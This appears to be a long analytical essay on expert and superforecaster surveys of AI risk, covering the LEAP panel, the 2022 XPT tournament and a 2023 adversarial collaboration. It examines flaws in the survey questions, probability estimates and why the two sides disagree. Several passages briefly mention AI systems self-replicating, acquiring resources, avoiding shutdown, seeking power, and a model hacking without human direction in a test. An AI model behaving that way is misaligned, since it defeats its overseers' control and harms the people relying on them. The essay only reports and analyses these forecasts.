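Each survey has five or six questions, with background information, past figures and rules for deciding the outcome. The rules can be strict. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had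 already released the models.

Panelists also explain each forecast. People and language models evaluate these explanations, and the best ones win prizes. The typical expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, and the typical superforecaster spent 90. Experts earn about $167 per survey, plus prizes for accuracy, but these prizes can't reward accurate forecasts about 2100 within most panelists' lifetimes.

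About 280 of the roughly 4,000 experts on the institute's recruitment lists took part, or 7%, an even lower share than in the AI Impacts survey. But Murphy and colleagues know more about who is missing. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who replied, while staff of the leading AI companies made up 18% of those invited and only 8% of those who replied. The institute corrects for this by giving more weight to under-represented groups, and found that this barely changed the results. But that check covered only the first three surveys, which asked about topics such as mathematics tests, electricity use and driverless taxis. Ties to effective altruism could easily make more difference to forecasts of mass death.

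### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

Many of the forecasts depend on which of three scenarios comes true by the end of 2030. The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not people use it. An ability counts only if the AI is about as reliable as a human professional and costs no more than paying one for the same working time.

If progress is slow, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. It can write a decent short story and book a family holiday, and robots can load the dishwasher in some homes, though slowly. If progress is moderate, AI can do almost any freelance programming job of up to five days, write a publishable novel and drive a taxi wherever a human could. If progress is rapid, AI finishes years of research in months or less, outperforms every freelance programmer and writes prize-winning novels, and a household robot can do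 the dishes and mend the plumbing.

The institute initially misreported how likely its experts thought these scenarios were. It had asked them what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The first version of the report presented these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios rather than as predicted shares of votes. As *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out, someone who thinks 30% of panelists will choose the slow scenario should answer 30% whether they are 99% sure of that share or only 51% sure.

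A forecaster's estimate of a scenario's vote share can differ greatly from the probability she gives that scenario. Suppose she thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects 90% of panelists to vote for it if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. Her best estimate of its vote share is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, which is 13 points above her probability. The blogger titotal uses a similar example in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. He suspects that many panelists answered the simpler question of how likely rapid progress was, and one superforecaster has admitted to doing so. Nobody can now tell which question each panelist answered.

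The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question, saying that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, but it can score the forecasts by counting the panelists' votes. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, added that its five main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepts that an error in one question out of 18 doesn't discredit the rest, though he says it was the question he most wanted answered. He would have asked directly for the probability of each scenario and added a second question that could be scored.

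*A major flaw* also objects that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, and that panelists had no way to say AI would hardly improve after 2025. People who see an ambitious scenario labelled "slow" may raise their expectations. One of the report's authors replied that panelists could choose the slow scenario as the best match for anything slower, and that some of them thought it had already come true. Still, a forecast that assumes slow progress doesn't cover a world in which AI has stalled.

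### Disasters, fraud and lost democracy

The panel's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about the dangers. These are the median expert's probabilities that AI causes a global catastrophe, killing over a tenth of humanity within five years:

| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

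This time the institute told panelists to assume a scenario and then asked for a probability, so the confusion over votes doesn't affect the table, though that confusion makes it harder to check whether the rows are consistent. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the overall 2% by 2050 would imply a 25% chance of rapid progress (0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1%), while the overall 5% by 2100 would imply a 37.5% chance. The rows needn't match exactly, because there is also a moderate scenario and the median answers to different questions may come from different people.

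The panel's risk estimates for 2050 and 2100 are five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, and the estimate for 2030 is more than twelve times as high. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves governments and the public less time to adapt. The institute cautions that the comparison only partly isolates the risk that rapid progress adds, because a forecaster who imagines rapid progress may also imagine other changes, such as greater tension between the US and China.

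The low figures for 2030 fit the panel's timelines, since someone who thinks artificial general intelligence is decades away has little reason to expect it to kill 800 million people by 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers the eighth survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that before 2100 most panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition requires AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with only a one-in-four chance of it by 2039.

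The panel's median expert also put the probability of a global catastrophe from any cause at 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Assuming rapid AI progress, the figure for 2100 was 15%, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI, compared with roughly 30% assuming slow progress. Some of the disagreement about AI's share is over when to attribute a catastrophe to AI. Panelists who gave it a large share argued that AI is becoming part of every route to catastrophe. For example, if both sides in a nuclear war used AI to interpret radar signals, one forecaster might attribute the war to AI and another to the two governments.

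The panel considered smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Panelists most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from a cyberattack, followed by military systems. Both experts and superforecasters gave even odds that the event, if it happens, will come by 2035, and a one-in-four chance that it will come by 2031. Multiplying those odds by the experts' 62% gives roughly a 31% chance of such an event by 2035 and a 16% chance by 2031.

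Fraud and other cybercrime will probably do more harm in ordinary years. The median expert expects the losses that victims report to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more in the rapid case. Rapid progress would therefore add $24 billion to the median forecast for 2031, about as much as the whole increase expected with slow progress. Both median forecasts imply slower growth than in recent years, at 14% a year with slow progress and 22% with rapid progress, compared with about 27% from 2022 to 2025. Many panelists expected criminals to gain from deepfakes and personalised messages faster than victims could learn to recognise them.

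The panel also considered whether AI might help destroy democracy. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, are authoritarian on an index from the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company. Without any assumption about AI, the median expert expects about two in 2040 as well. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies in the group will have become authoritarian by then, and a 5% chance that five or more of the ten countries will be authoritarian. The number of people affected would depend on which countries changed. Italy and Canada together have about 100 million inhabitants, while the United States and India have about 1.8 billion. This could happen without any deaths, so it might not be counted in a forecast of global catastrophe.

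### Longer and richer lives

In the tenth survey, from June and July 2026, the same panel answered questions about AI's benefits. About 2.5 million people died of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS or malaria in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a median expert forecast of 1.65 million such deaths in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid.

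Many panelists doubted that new treatments would make much difference soon. People die of these diseases largely because they are poor and their health systems are weak, and a drug discovered by AI still has to reach a village clinic. Several others thought AI could reduce poverty itself. The rapid scenario describes what AI can do, not how people use it, so this forecast also depends on whether governments and aid agencies use it.

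The median expert expects life expectancy in the United States, now 79, to reach 85 by 2100 with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. With rapid progress, economic growth in rich countries would rise from about 2% a year to 5% in 2050, enough to double an economy in about 14 years instead of 35. Growth in poorer countries would be close to 6%, about the same as in the 2000s. Some panelists feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off the usual route out of poverty, in which people leave farms for factories.

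Most groups did not expect any of this to make people much more satisfied with their lives. The world's average life satisfaction on the Cantril ladder, a scale from 0 to 10, was 5.44 in 2025. Most groups' median forecasts for 2040 were about 5.5 or 5.6 however fast AI improved, and no median in any scenario was above 6.1. Panelists noted that the average had hardly moved during the 2008 financial crisis, Covid or the recent inflation. Some thought the new wealth would go to a few people, or that many people would lose their sense of purpose.

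People may still value AI highly. The median expert predicted that American chatbot users would want about $450 on average to give up AI for a month in 2026, and $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. A minority of heavy users accounts for much of this average. Someone can also depend on a tool at work without being happier for having it, especially if all her competitors use it too.

The eighth survey, from April and May, suggests another reason for doubt. Among experts, 72.7% expected AI to make Americans better at solving problems over the next 20 years, but 68.4% expected it to make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. So did 66.7% of the public and 50.9% of superforecasters. In an earlier survey, the median expert predicted that 15% of American adults would use AI for companionship every day by 2030 and 30% by 2040, up from 6% in 2025. Thirty percent of today's adult population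 would be about 80 million people.

In the same survey, 57.5% of experts still expected AI's impact on the United States to be positive, as did 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public. These figures are shares of people, not probabilities of a good outcome, so an expert who was only slightly hopeful counts as much as one who was certain.

### What a flat average can hide

The panel's forecasts for the Cantril ladder are the closest it has come to forecasting human suffering. A median of 5.5 means the typical panelist thinks the world average is about as likely to end up above 5.5 as below it. So most of the panel doesn't expect AI to make life much worse for people in general by 2040, and disagrees with the claim that widespread misery is the most likely result of rapid AI progress.

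But the median gives almost no information about unlikely outcomes. Suppose a panelist sees a 90% chance that the average stays at 5.5 and a 10% chance that it collapses to 2. Her expected score is 5.15, but her median forecast is 5.5, the same as that of someone who thinks a collapse is impossible. She could raise the chance of collapse to 49% without changing her median. For many questions the institute also asks for 25th and 75th percentiles, but these can't show a danger that a panelist considers less than 25% likely.

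Severe suffering could also be concentrated among relatively few people. If 400 million people each dropped three steps, the world average would fall by about 0.15. A rise of about 0.16 for everyone else, which they might barely notice, would offset that fall. A forecast of 5.5 is therefore compatible with both this outcome and one in which nobody's life changes.

The panelists' own argument from history shows how little the average changes during disasters. Covid killed millions of people and shut many millions more in their homes, yet the average stayed about the same. An AI disaster on that scale might not change it much either. The forecasts also stop at 2040, before most of the catastrophic risk that the panel expects. A forecast of how many people will put themselves on step 3 or below would be more useful for judging the danger of extreme suffering.

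The experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be at least as great as that of agriculture. If they took this possibility seriously, one might expect their forecasts for life satisfaction to vary more across the scenarios. Perhaps they think good and bad effects would cancel out, or that people adapt to almost anything, but some may simply have assumed that a flat trend would continue.

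### From more than 10% to 0.3%

The Delphi study produced much higher probabilities of catastrophe than LEAP did. The table compares the main figures. The 16% is approximate because it is the product of two of the panel's medians.

| Study | Event | Deadline | Whose answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study, late 2025 | AI's dangerous capabilities cause over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in damage or civilisation-scale harm to such things as rights | Late 2030 | Mean of experts | 21.5% |
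| LEAP, mid-2026 | AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage | 2031 | Median expert | about 16% |
| LEAP, mid-2026 | AI-caused global catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | 2030 | Median expert | 0.3% |
| LEAP, mid-2026 | The same | 2100 | Median expert | 5% |
| AI Impacts, late 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Median researcher | 10% |

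The Delphi study's 21.5% is about 70 times LEAP's 0.3%, although both concern roughly the same period. The threshold of harm could explain all of this difference. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described the Delphi figure as a one-in-five chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do harm on a scale that could kill millions, but an expert could also choose the top level because she expected $100 billion in losses. If only a third of the 21.5% reflected expected deaths, about 7% would remain. LEAP's threshold is around 800 million deaths, 800 times the Delphi study's one million. If events that kill 800 times as many people are 800 times rarer, the 7% becomes about 0.009%, far below LEAP's figure. If they are only 28 times rarer (the square root of 800), it becomes 0.25%, close to LEAP's 0.3%. Nobody knows the right factor for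 AI, but the two figures needn't conflict.

The deadline doesn't affect that comparison, but it greatly affects others. LEAP puts the chance of a major harm event at 62% by 2050, but at about 16% by 2031. Its estimate for a global catastrophe by 2100 is 5%, which is 17 times its estimate for one by 2030.

The Delphi figures are also higher because they are means, while LEAP's are medians. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the mean was 1.8 times the median, and in the previous round it was more than three times as high. If the Delphi answers were equally lopsided, the median for dangerous capabilities would be between about 7% and 12%. The Delphi answers may be less lopsided, since the experts read one another's reasons and could revise their estimates.

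The format of the question probably affected the answers too. A Delphi expert who had no idea what would happen and spread her 100 points evenly over the five levels of harm would give catastrophe 20%, very close to the highest figures in the study. Psychologists have found that people who divide a total among listed options tend towards equal shares. But most risks in the study got well below 20%, so the experts were not just spreading their points evenly.

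LEAP's panelists gave a probability for one event at a time, which avoids this problem, but people find it hard to express very small chances. The institute itself published a 2023 experiment in which the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to one in 15 million when people saw examples of rare events and answered in the form "1 in X". *A major flaw* cites the experiment, and one of LEAP's authors replied that it shows a specific difficulty with measuring low probabilities and that the institute is testing how much such effects influence LEAP's results. Until it publishes those tests, the difference between 0.3% and, say, 0.03% shouldn't carry much weight.

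Finally, the two studies asked different people. The Delphi experts specialise in AI risk and governance, while LEAP gives equal weight to computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. Murphy and colleagues found few differences between the four groups, but they were comparing forecasts about progress and adoption. Specialists in AI risk may know more about the danger than economists do, or they may have chosen the field because they were already worried.

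### The gaps that remain

Comparing the Delphi study's 21.5% with LEAP's 16% removes most of the difference in threshold, but the two forecasts are still inconsistent. Any single event that killed more than a million people or did more than $100 billion of damage would also meet LEAP's lower threshold. LEAP's forecast also covers every kind of AI-driven event, while the Delphi figure covers only one of that study's 24 risks. LEAP's probability should therefore be the higher of the two, but it is lower.

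Some of this difference arises because the two groups answered different questions. The Delphi experts could add up small losses over five years and count lost privacy or abolished rights, while LEAP's question is about a single event that causes deaths or financial damage. The use of means and the division of points could account for more of the difference. Only a survey that put the same question to both groups would show how much disagreement remains.

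AI Impacts' 10% is twice LEAP's 5%, but it has no deadline and covers an outcome in which people lose all power without dying. LEAP's figure for 2100 is also 10% if AI progress is rapid. A researcher who assumes rapid progress could therefore answer 10% and disagree with the LEAP experts only about the speed of AI.

Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2036 is harder to reconcile with the panel's. The median LEAP expert gives a 2% chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Extinction by 2036 would count towards that 2%, so Hubinger gives a worse disaster, with an earlier deadline, more than five times the probability. The expert's figure rises only to 5% if AI progress is assumed to be rapid. Differences in wording can't explain this gap, though Hubinger is one person and half of the panel's experts gave 2% or more.

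## Why worried and sceptical forecasters do not converge

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought worried and sceptical forecasters together and paid them to argue about AI, and hardly anyone changed their mind either time. The two sides could explain each other's arguments fairly well, but they started from different assumptions about how the world changes. They were also much closer on whether AI will make people miserable than on whether it will kill everyone.

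### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts took part in the XPT, estimating the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and disease. They worked alone at first, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants had incentives both to forecast accurately and to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

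The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI-caused global catastrophe (more than 10% of people dead), the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

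Some participants blamed the format. In the comments on that announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then waiting what felt like over a week for feedback, by which time the reasoning was no longer fresh. Other people's notes often looked hasty, and the dozen teammates were mostly anonymous usernames. Another participant had wanted to set up calls, and couldn't remember ever changing anyone's mind in a comment thread. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

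Others doubted the quality of the debate. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes one participant who noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Scott Alexander reviewed the results in *The Extinction Tournament* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI and extinction.

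The organisers, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, because nobody would be able to embarrass them over a forecast for 2100. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other participants were. This fits the explanation, but an unbiased forecaster who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100.

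Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. Knowledge of AI can't easily explain that, so some of the disagreement probably comes from how dangerous people think the world is in general.

### A second attempt, with more effort

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people and much more support. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The other 11 were AI safety researchers and similar experts whom it expected to give more than 10%. Participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

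The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would resolve their disagreement. The sceptics read a set of articles arguing for concern, and most of them questioned outside experts in hour-long sessions. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31.

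| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Median at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Range at the end | 2.4% to 55% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, which they could have learned without taking part. The arguments themselves seem to have changed people's views very little.

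Misunderstanding does not explain the disagreement well. In a survey at the end of the project, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other side had written. The one notable gap was that the sceptics left out the worried group's first argument, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. A reader pointed this out in a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project.

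### What would change their minds

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about a larger question. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and tested a few dozen of the best, nearly all of which will have an answer by 2030. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event in question was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

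The crux that did most to bring the two sides together was whether METR, or a group like it, will conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with a sceptic they call Blake and a worried participant they call Yael.

| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
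| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Existential catastrophe, current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Existential catastrophe if testers find them | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Existential catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

By Yael's own numbers, her estimate should not change on average, since 0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% is 22.9%. But Blake thinks the alarming result is less likely than she does. If the chance of that result is 22.2%, a compromise between their probabilities for it, Yael's expected estimate is 0.222 × 30.5% + 0.778 × 19.4%, or 21.9%. Blake's stays at 0.20%. So the best question anyone found should close, on average, about one percentage point of a gap of nearly 23. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and get a similar reduction of about 5%.

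If testers found the abilities, both forecasters would become more worried, and the gap between them would grow to about 30 points. It would narrow only if several more years passed without such a finding, because Yael would then become less worried.

Sceptics can't expect their estimates to change much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of later raising her estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the whole 0.1%. A much larger increase would have to come from something she considers very unlikely.

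One such event may already have nearly happened. The median sceptic gave a 5% chance, and the median worried participant 30%, that by 2030 a developer would try to disable or destroy one of its own expensive AI systems after it sought power. Qualifying behaviour included hacking without human direction. The Hugging Face break-in might count, though it is debatable whether behaviour in a hacking test qualifies and whether OpenAI's response amounted to disabling a system. The median sceptic predicted that even such an event would leave the risk at only 0.2%.

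For each group, the most informative question that would be resolved by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of five named AI alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median worried participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change theirs. The median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1% if the typical superforecaster's reached 5%. Presumably participants assumed that experts who changed their minds would have seen convincing evidence, but each group assumed this mainly of its own experts.

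Economic growth was a poor crux for a different reason. The median worried participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, compared with 2% for the median sceptic. But participants disagreed about how such growth would affect the risk of catastrophe. Ten thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four saw no effect. Some of the eight reasoned that companies could hardly earn that much from AI systems they couldn't control.

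### Extinction and misery

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. The median probability was 90% among sceptics and 88% among worried participants. The groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics thought that some important tasks would need people for a long time, that robots would lag behind software, and that people might choose not to use the most powerful systems widely.

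The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that give them a reason to kill people, how well society would respond, and how hard it is to kill everyone. The last disagreement explains only part of the gap. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the groups' medians were still 32% and 1%.

At a participant's suggestion, the researchers added a survey of outcomes short of extinction. One was a fall in the human population to less than half its 2023 level. Another was a fall in average life evaluation, on a scale up to 10, to below 4. From the 2025 world average on the Cantril ladder, that would be a drop of about a step and a half. These are the median answers, with "any bad outcome" covering extinction, a halved population and life evaluation below 4:

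| Outcome | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes extinction by 2100 | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI unintentionally causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause extinction by 2100 | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Misuse of AI pushes life evaluation below 4 by 2100 | 2% | 4% |
| Any bad outcome before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Any bad outcome from 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Any bad outcome from 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
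| Any bad outcome in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics were more worried than the other group about misery caused by misuse of AI. The two groups' median forecasts were within a factor of ten for misery caused directly by an AI system and for a halving of the population, but they differed by a factor of hundreds for extinction caused by AI itself.

The survey's design explains part of this reversal. The outcomes were mutually exclusive, so a participant who gave a large share to extinction had less left for misery. But this doesn't explain all of it. As a share of the 80% or so of futures without an existential catastrophe, the worried group's 2% becomes 2.5%, which is still below the sceptics' 4%.

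The two groups differ much less about severe harm that leaves most or many people alive than about existential catastrophe. The worried group's three extinction figures add up to 15.5%, which leaves about 20% of the 35% for a halved population or widespread misery before 2100. The sceptics' extinction figures add up to 0.06%, leaving about 7.5%. These remainders are rough, because medians can't be added and subtracted exactly, but the ratio between them is something like three to one, compared with about 170 to one for existential catastrophe. Two people who disagree about extinction could therefore agree that AI has a serious chance of causing terrible suffering this century.

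The near agreement over 1,000 years deserves less weight, because the worried group expected nearly all of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics expected it to be spread over the whole millennium. Nobody has shown any skill at forecasting that far ahead, either. The comparison between 35% and 7.6% is more relevant to people alive now, and it still shows a large disagreement.

### Whether knowledge explains the gap

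If sceptics don't know the arguments, teaching them should narrow the disagreement. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts, about 10% of those he emailed, how well they knew certain ideas in AI safety. Only 21% knew at least a fair amount about "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to stay switched on and gather resources. Another 63% had at most heard of it.

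Respondents who knew AI safety concepts were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it. Field divides his respondents into those who see AI as a tool people can control and those who see it as an agent people can't control. He suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety research.

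The link is weak, though. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. About 9% of the respondents were AI safety researchers, most of whom Field found through the fellowship that funded his survey. They know these terms from their work, which they chose partly because they were worried, so they alone could have produced much of the correlation.

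Field also ran a small experiment in which he randomly gave each person one of four texts, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article about AI, and asked for their opinions before and after reading. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. Only 87 people completed this part, about 22 per text, so he could have missed a modest effect, and people learn little from a few minutes of reading. The 2023 collaboration was a stronger test because the sceptics spent about 80 hours on the subject. Their median forecast rose by 0.02 percentage points.

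The sceptics don't obviously know more, either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the tournament's short-term questions.

### How people end up on each side

Selection explains more of the disagreement. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the 2023 project and has long supported work on AI risk, recommended some of the worried participants. People who find the arguments for AI risk convincing are more likely to make a career of working on it, so specialists' estimates are high partly because of who enters the field.

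Superforecasters are a selected group too. Their records come mostly from short-term questions, where predicting that nothing dramatic will happen is usually right. That habit may help or mislead them when the question is about a new technology and the year 2100.

Personality may also matter. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that the sceptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines, and some early reviewers guessed that the worried group was more open to unusual ideas. Nobody gave the participants a personality test, so this is speculation. Selection of any kind can explain why the groups began far apart, but not why they were still far apart after two months of discussion.

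### Starting assumptions

Forecasters who agree about the evidence can still disagree about the risk because they started with different estimates. Suppose one puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 20%, and both see a result that they agree is three times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. Each should triple her odds, which moves the first to 0.3% and the second to 43%. The gap between them more than doubles, although neither has made a mistake. To reach 20%, the first forecaster would need evidence about 250 times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't, and a conversation is unlikely to provide that.

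The participants started from different precedents. Sceptics observed that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The worried group pointed to the extinction of many large animals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that humanity would go extinct, while the worried group thought it was that humanity would survive alongside something much smarter.

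The worried group also put more weight on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. One reader of the institute's summary suggested that the difference just follows from arguing against precedent, since anyone who says the future will be unlike the past has to explain why. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong whatever the reason for making them, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a bad sign. He added that AI safety researchers have more to lose by changing their minds, because if they are right, their work is among the most important in history.

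This reply is partly persuasive, but it assumes that the superforecasters' records make them reliable on questions like this one, which is part of what the two sides dispute. Of the explanations here, different starting assumptions best fit the results. They explain why forecasts moved little after long discussion, why the two sides made similar forecasts about capable AI, and why neither side was interested in whether the other side's experts change their minds.

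### How fast institutions respond

Sceptics often said that people would notice dangerous AI and act in time, yet on four of the five policy questions they thought action by 2030 less likely than the worried group did. The median sceptic gave a 10% chance that by 2030 the US government would require AI systems to be tested before release, while the median worried participant gave 80%. The sceptics' confidence seems to rest on having more time, because governments can be slow and still succeed if dangerous systems are many decades away and smaller accidents come first. The median sceptic also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 without using it widely, compared with 4% in the worried group.

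Government action is also the only factor shown to have changed anyone's forecast. Three worried participants lowered their estimates because of it. Yet when the researchers asked about mandatory testing as a possible crux, the median worried participant said it would make no difference. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge the apparent inconsistency. People may be poor judges of what would change their minds, which would make all the crux results less reliable.

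The worried group's answers to another question raise the same doubt. The researchers asked how likely an existential catastrophe would be if AI had killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The median answer after about ten minutes' thought was 37%, well above the group's usual estimate. When participants spent about an hour on a version of the question, the median was 17%, below the usual estimate.

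## How far forecasts of rare disasters can be checked

When two forecasters disagree about the chance of rain, a few months of forecasts are enough to show who was right. If one puts the chance of a disaster at 0.1% and the other at 5%, finding out could take centuries, because both think the disaster probably won't happen.

### How many questions it takes

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score. The score for one forecast is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 every time. A forecaster gets the best average score by stating the probability she believes.

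If the disaster doesn't happen, the forecaster who said 0.1% scores 0.000001 and the one who said 5% scores 0.0025, where lower is better and both scores are almost perfect. If it does happen, they score 0.998 and 0.903, which are both terrible. The first forecaster beats the second by about 0.0025 on each question where no disaster happens, but does worse by about 0.096 when one does, so one disaster cancels out her lead from about 38 questions without one.

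Suppose that each forecaster repeats her forecast for a long series of similar, independent questions. By the rule of three, a forecast of p starts to look wrong after about 3/p questions with no disaster. The forecaster who said 5% would look wrong after about 60 such questions. If she had said 1%, it would take about 300.

Some published forecasts are much closer together. LEAP's median expert gives a 0.3% chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2030, and a dashboard of forecasts by AI models gives 0.47%. Telling those two apart would take about 14,000 questions, with a 5% risk of a mistake in each direction.

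If each question covered a decade, 60 questions asked one after another would take 600 years, and AI at the end would have little in common with AI at the start. Asking about 60 kinds of disaster at once would be quicker, but skill at forecasting epidemics might not carry over to AI, and one war could set off several of the disasters together. Researchers therefore rely on indirect checks.

### Short-run questions

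The most obvious check is to see how the same people did on questions that already have answers. By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned in 2022 to what then happened in AI:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
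| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. On the Olympiad question, a forecaster who said 2.3% would get a Brier score of 0.95 and one who said 8.6% would get 0.84, both far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. But these four results are not independent, because all of them resulted from the same general improvement in language models.

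The experts forecast AI more accurately than the superforecasters but climate technology less accurately, because they expected more change in both fields. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million.

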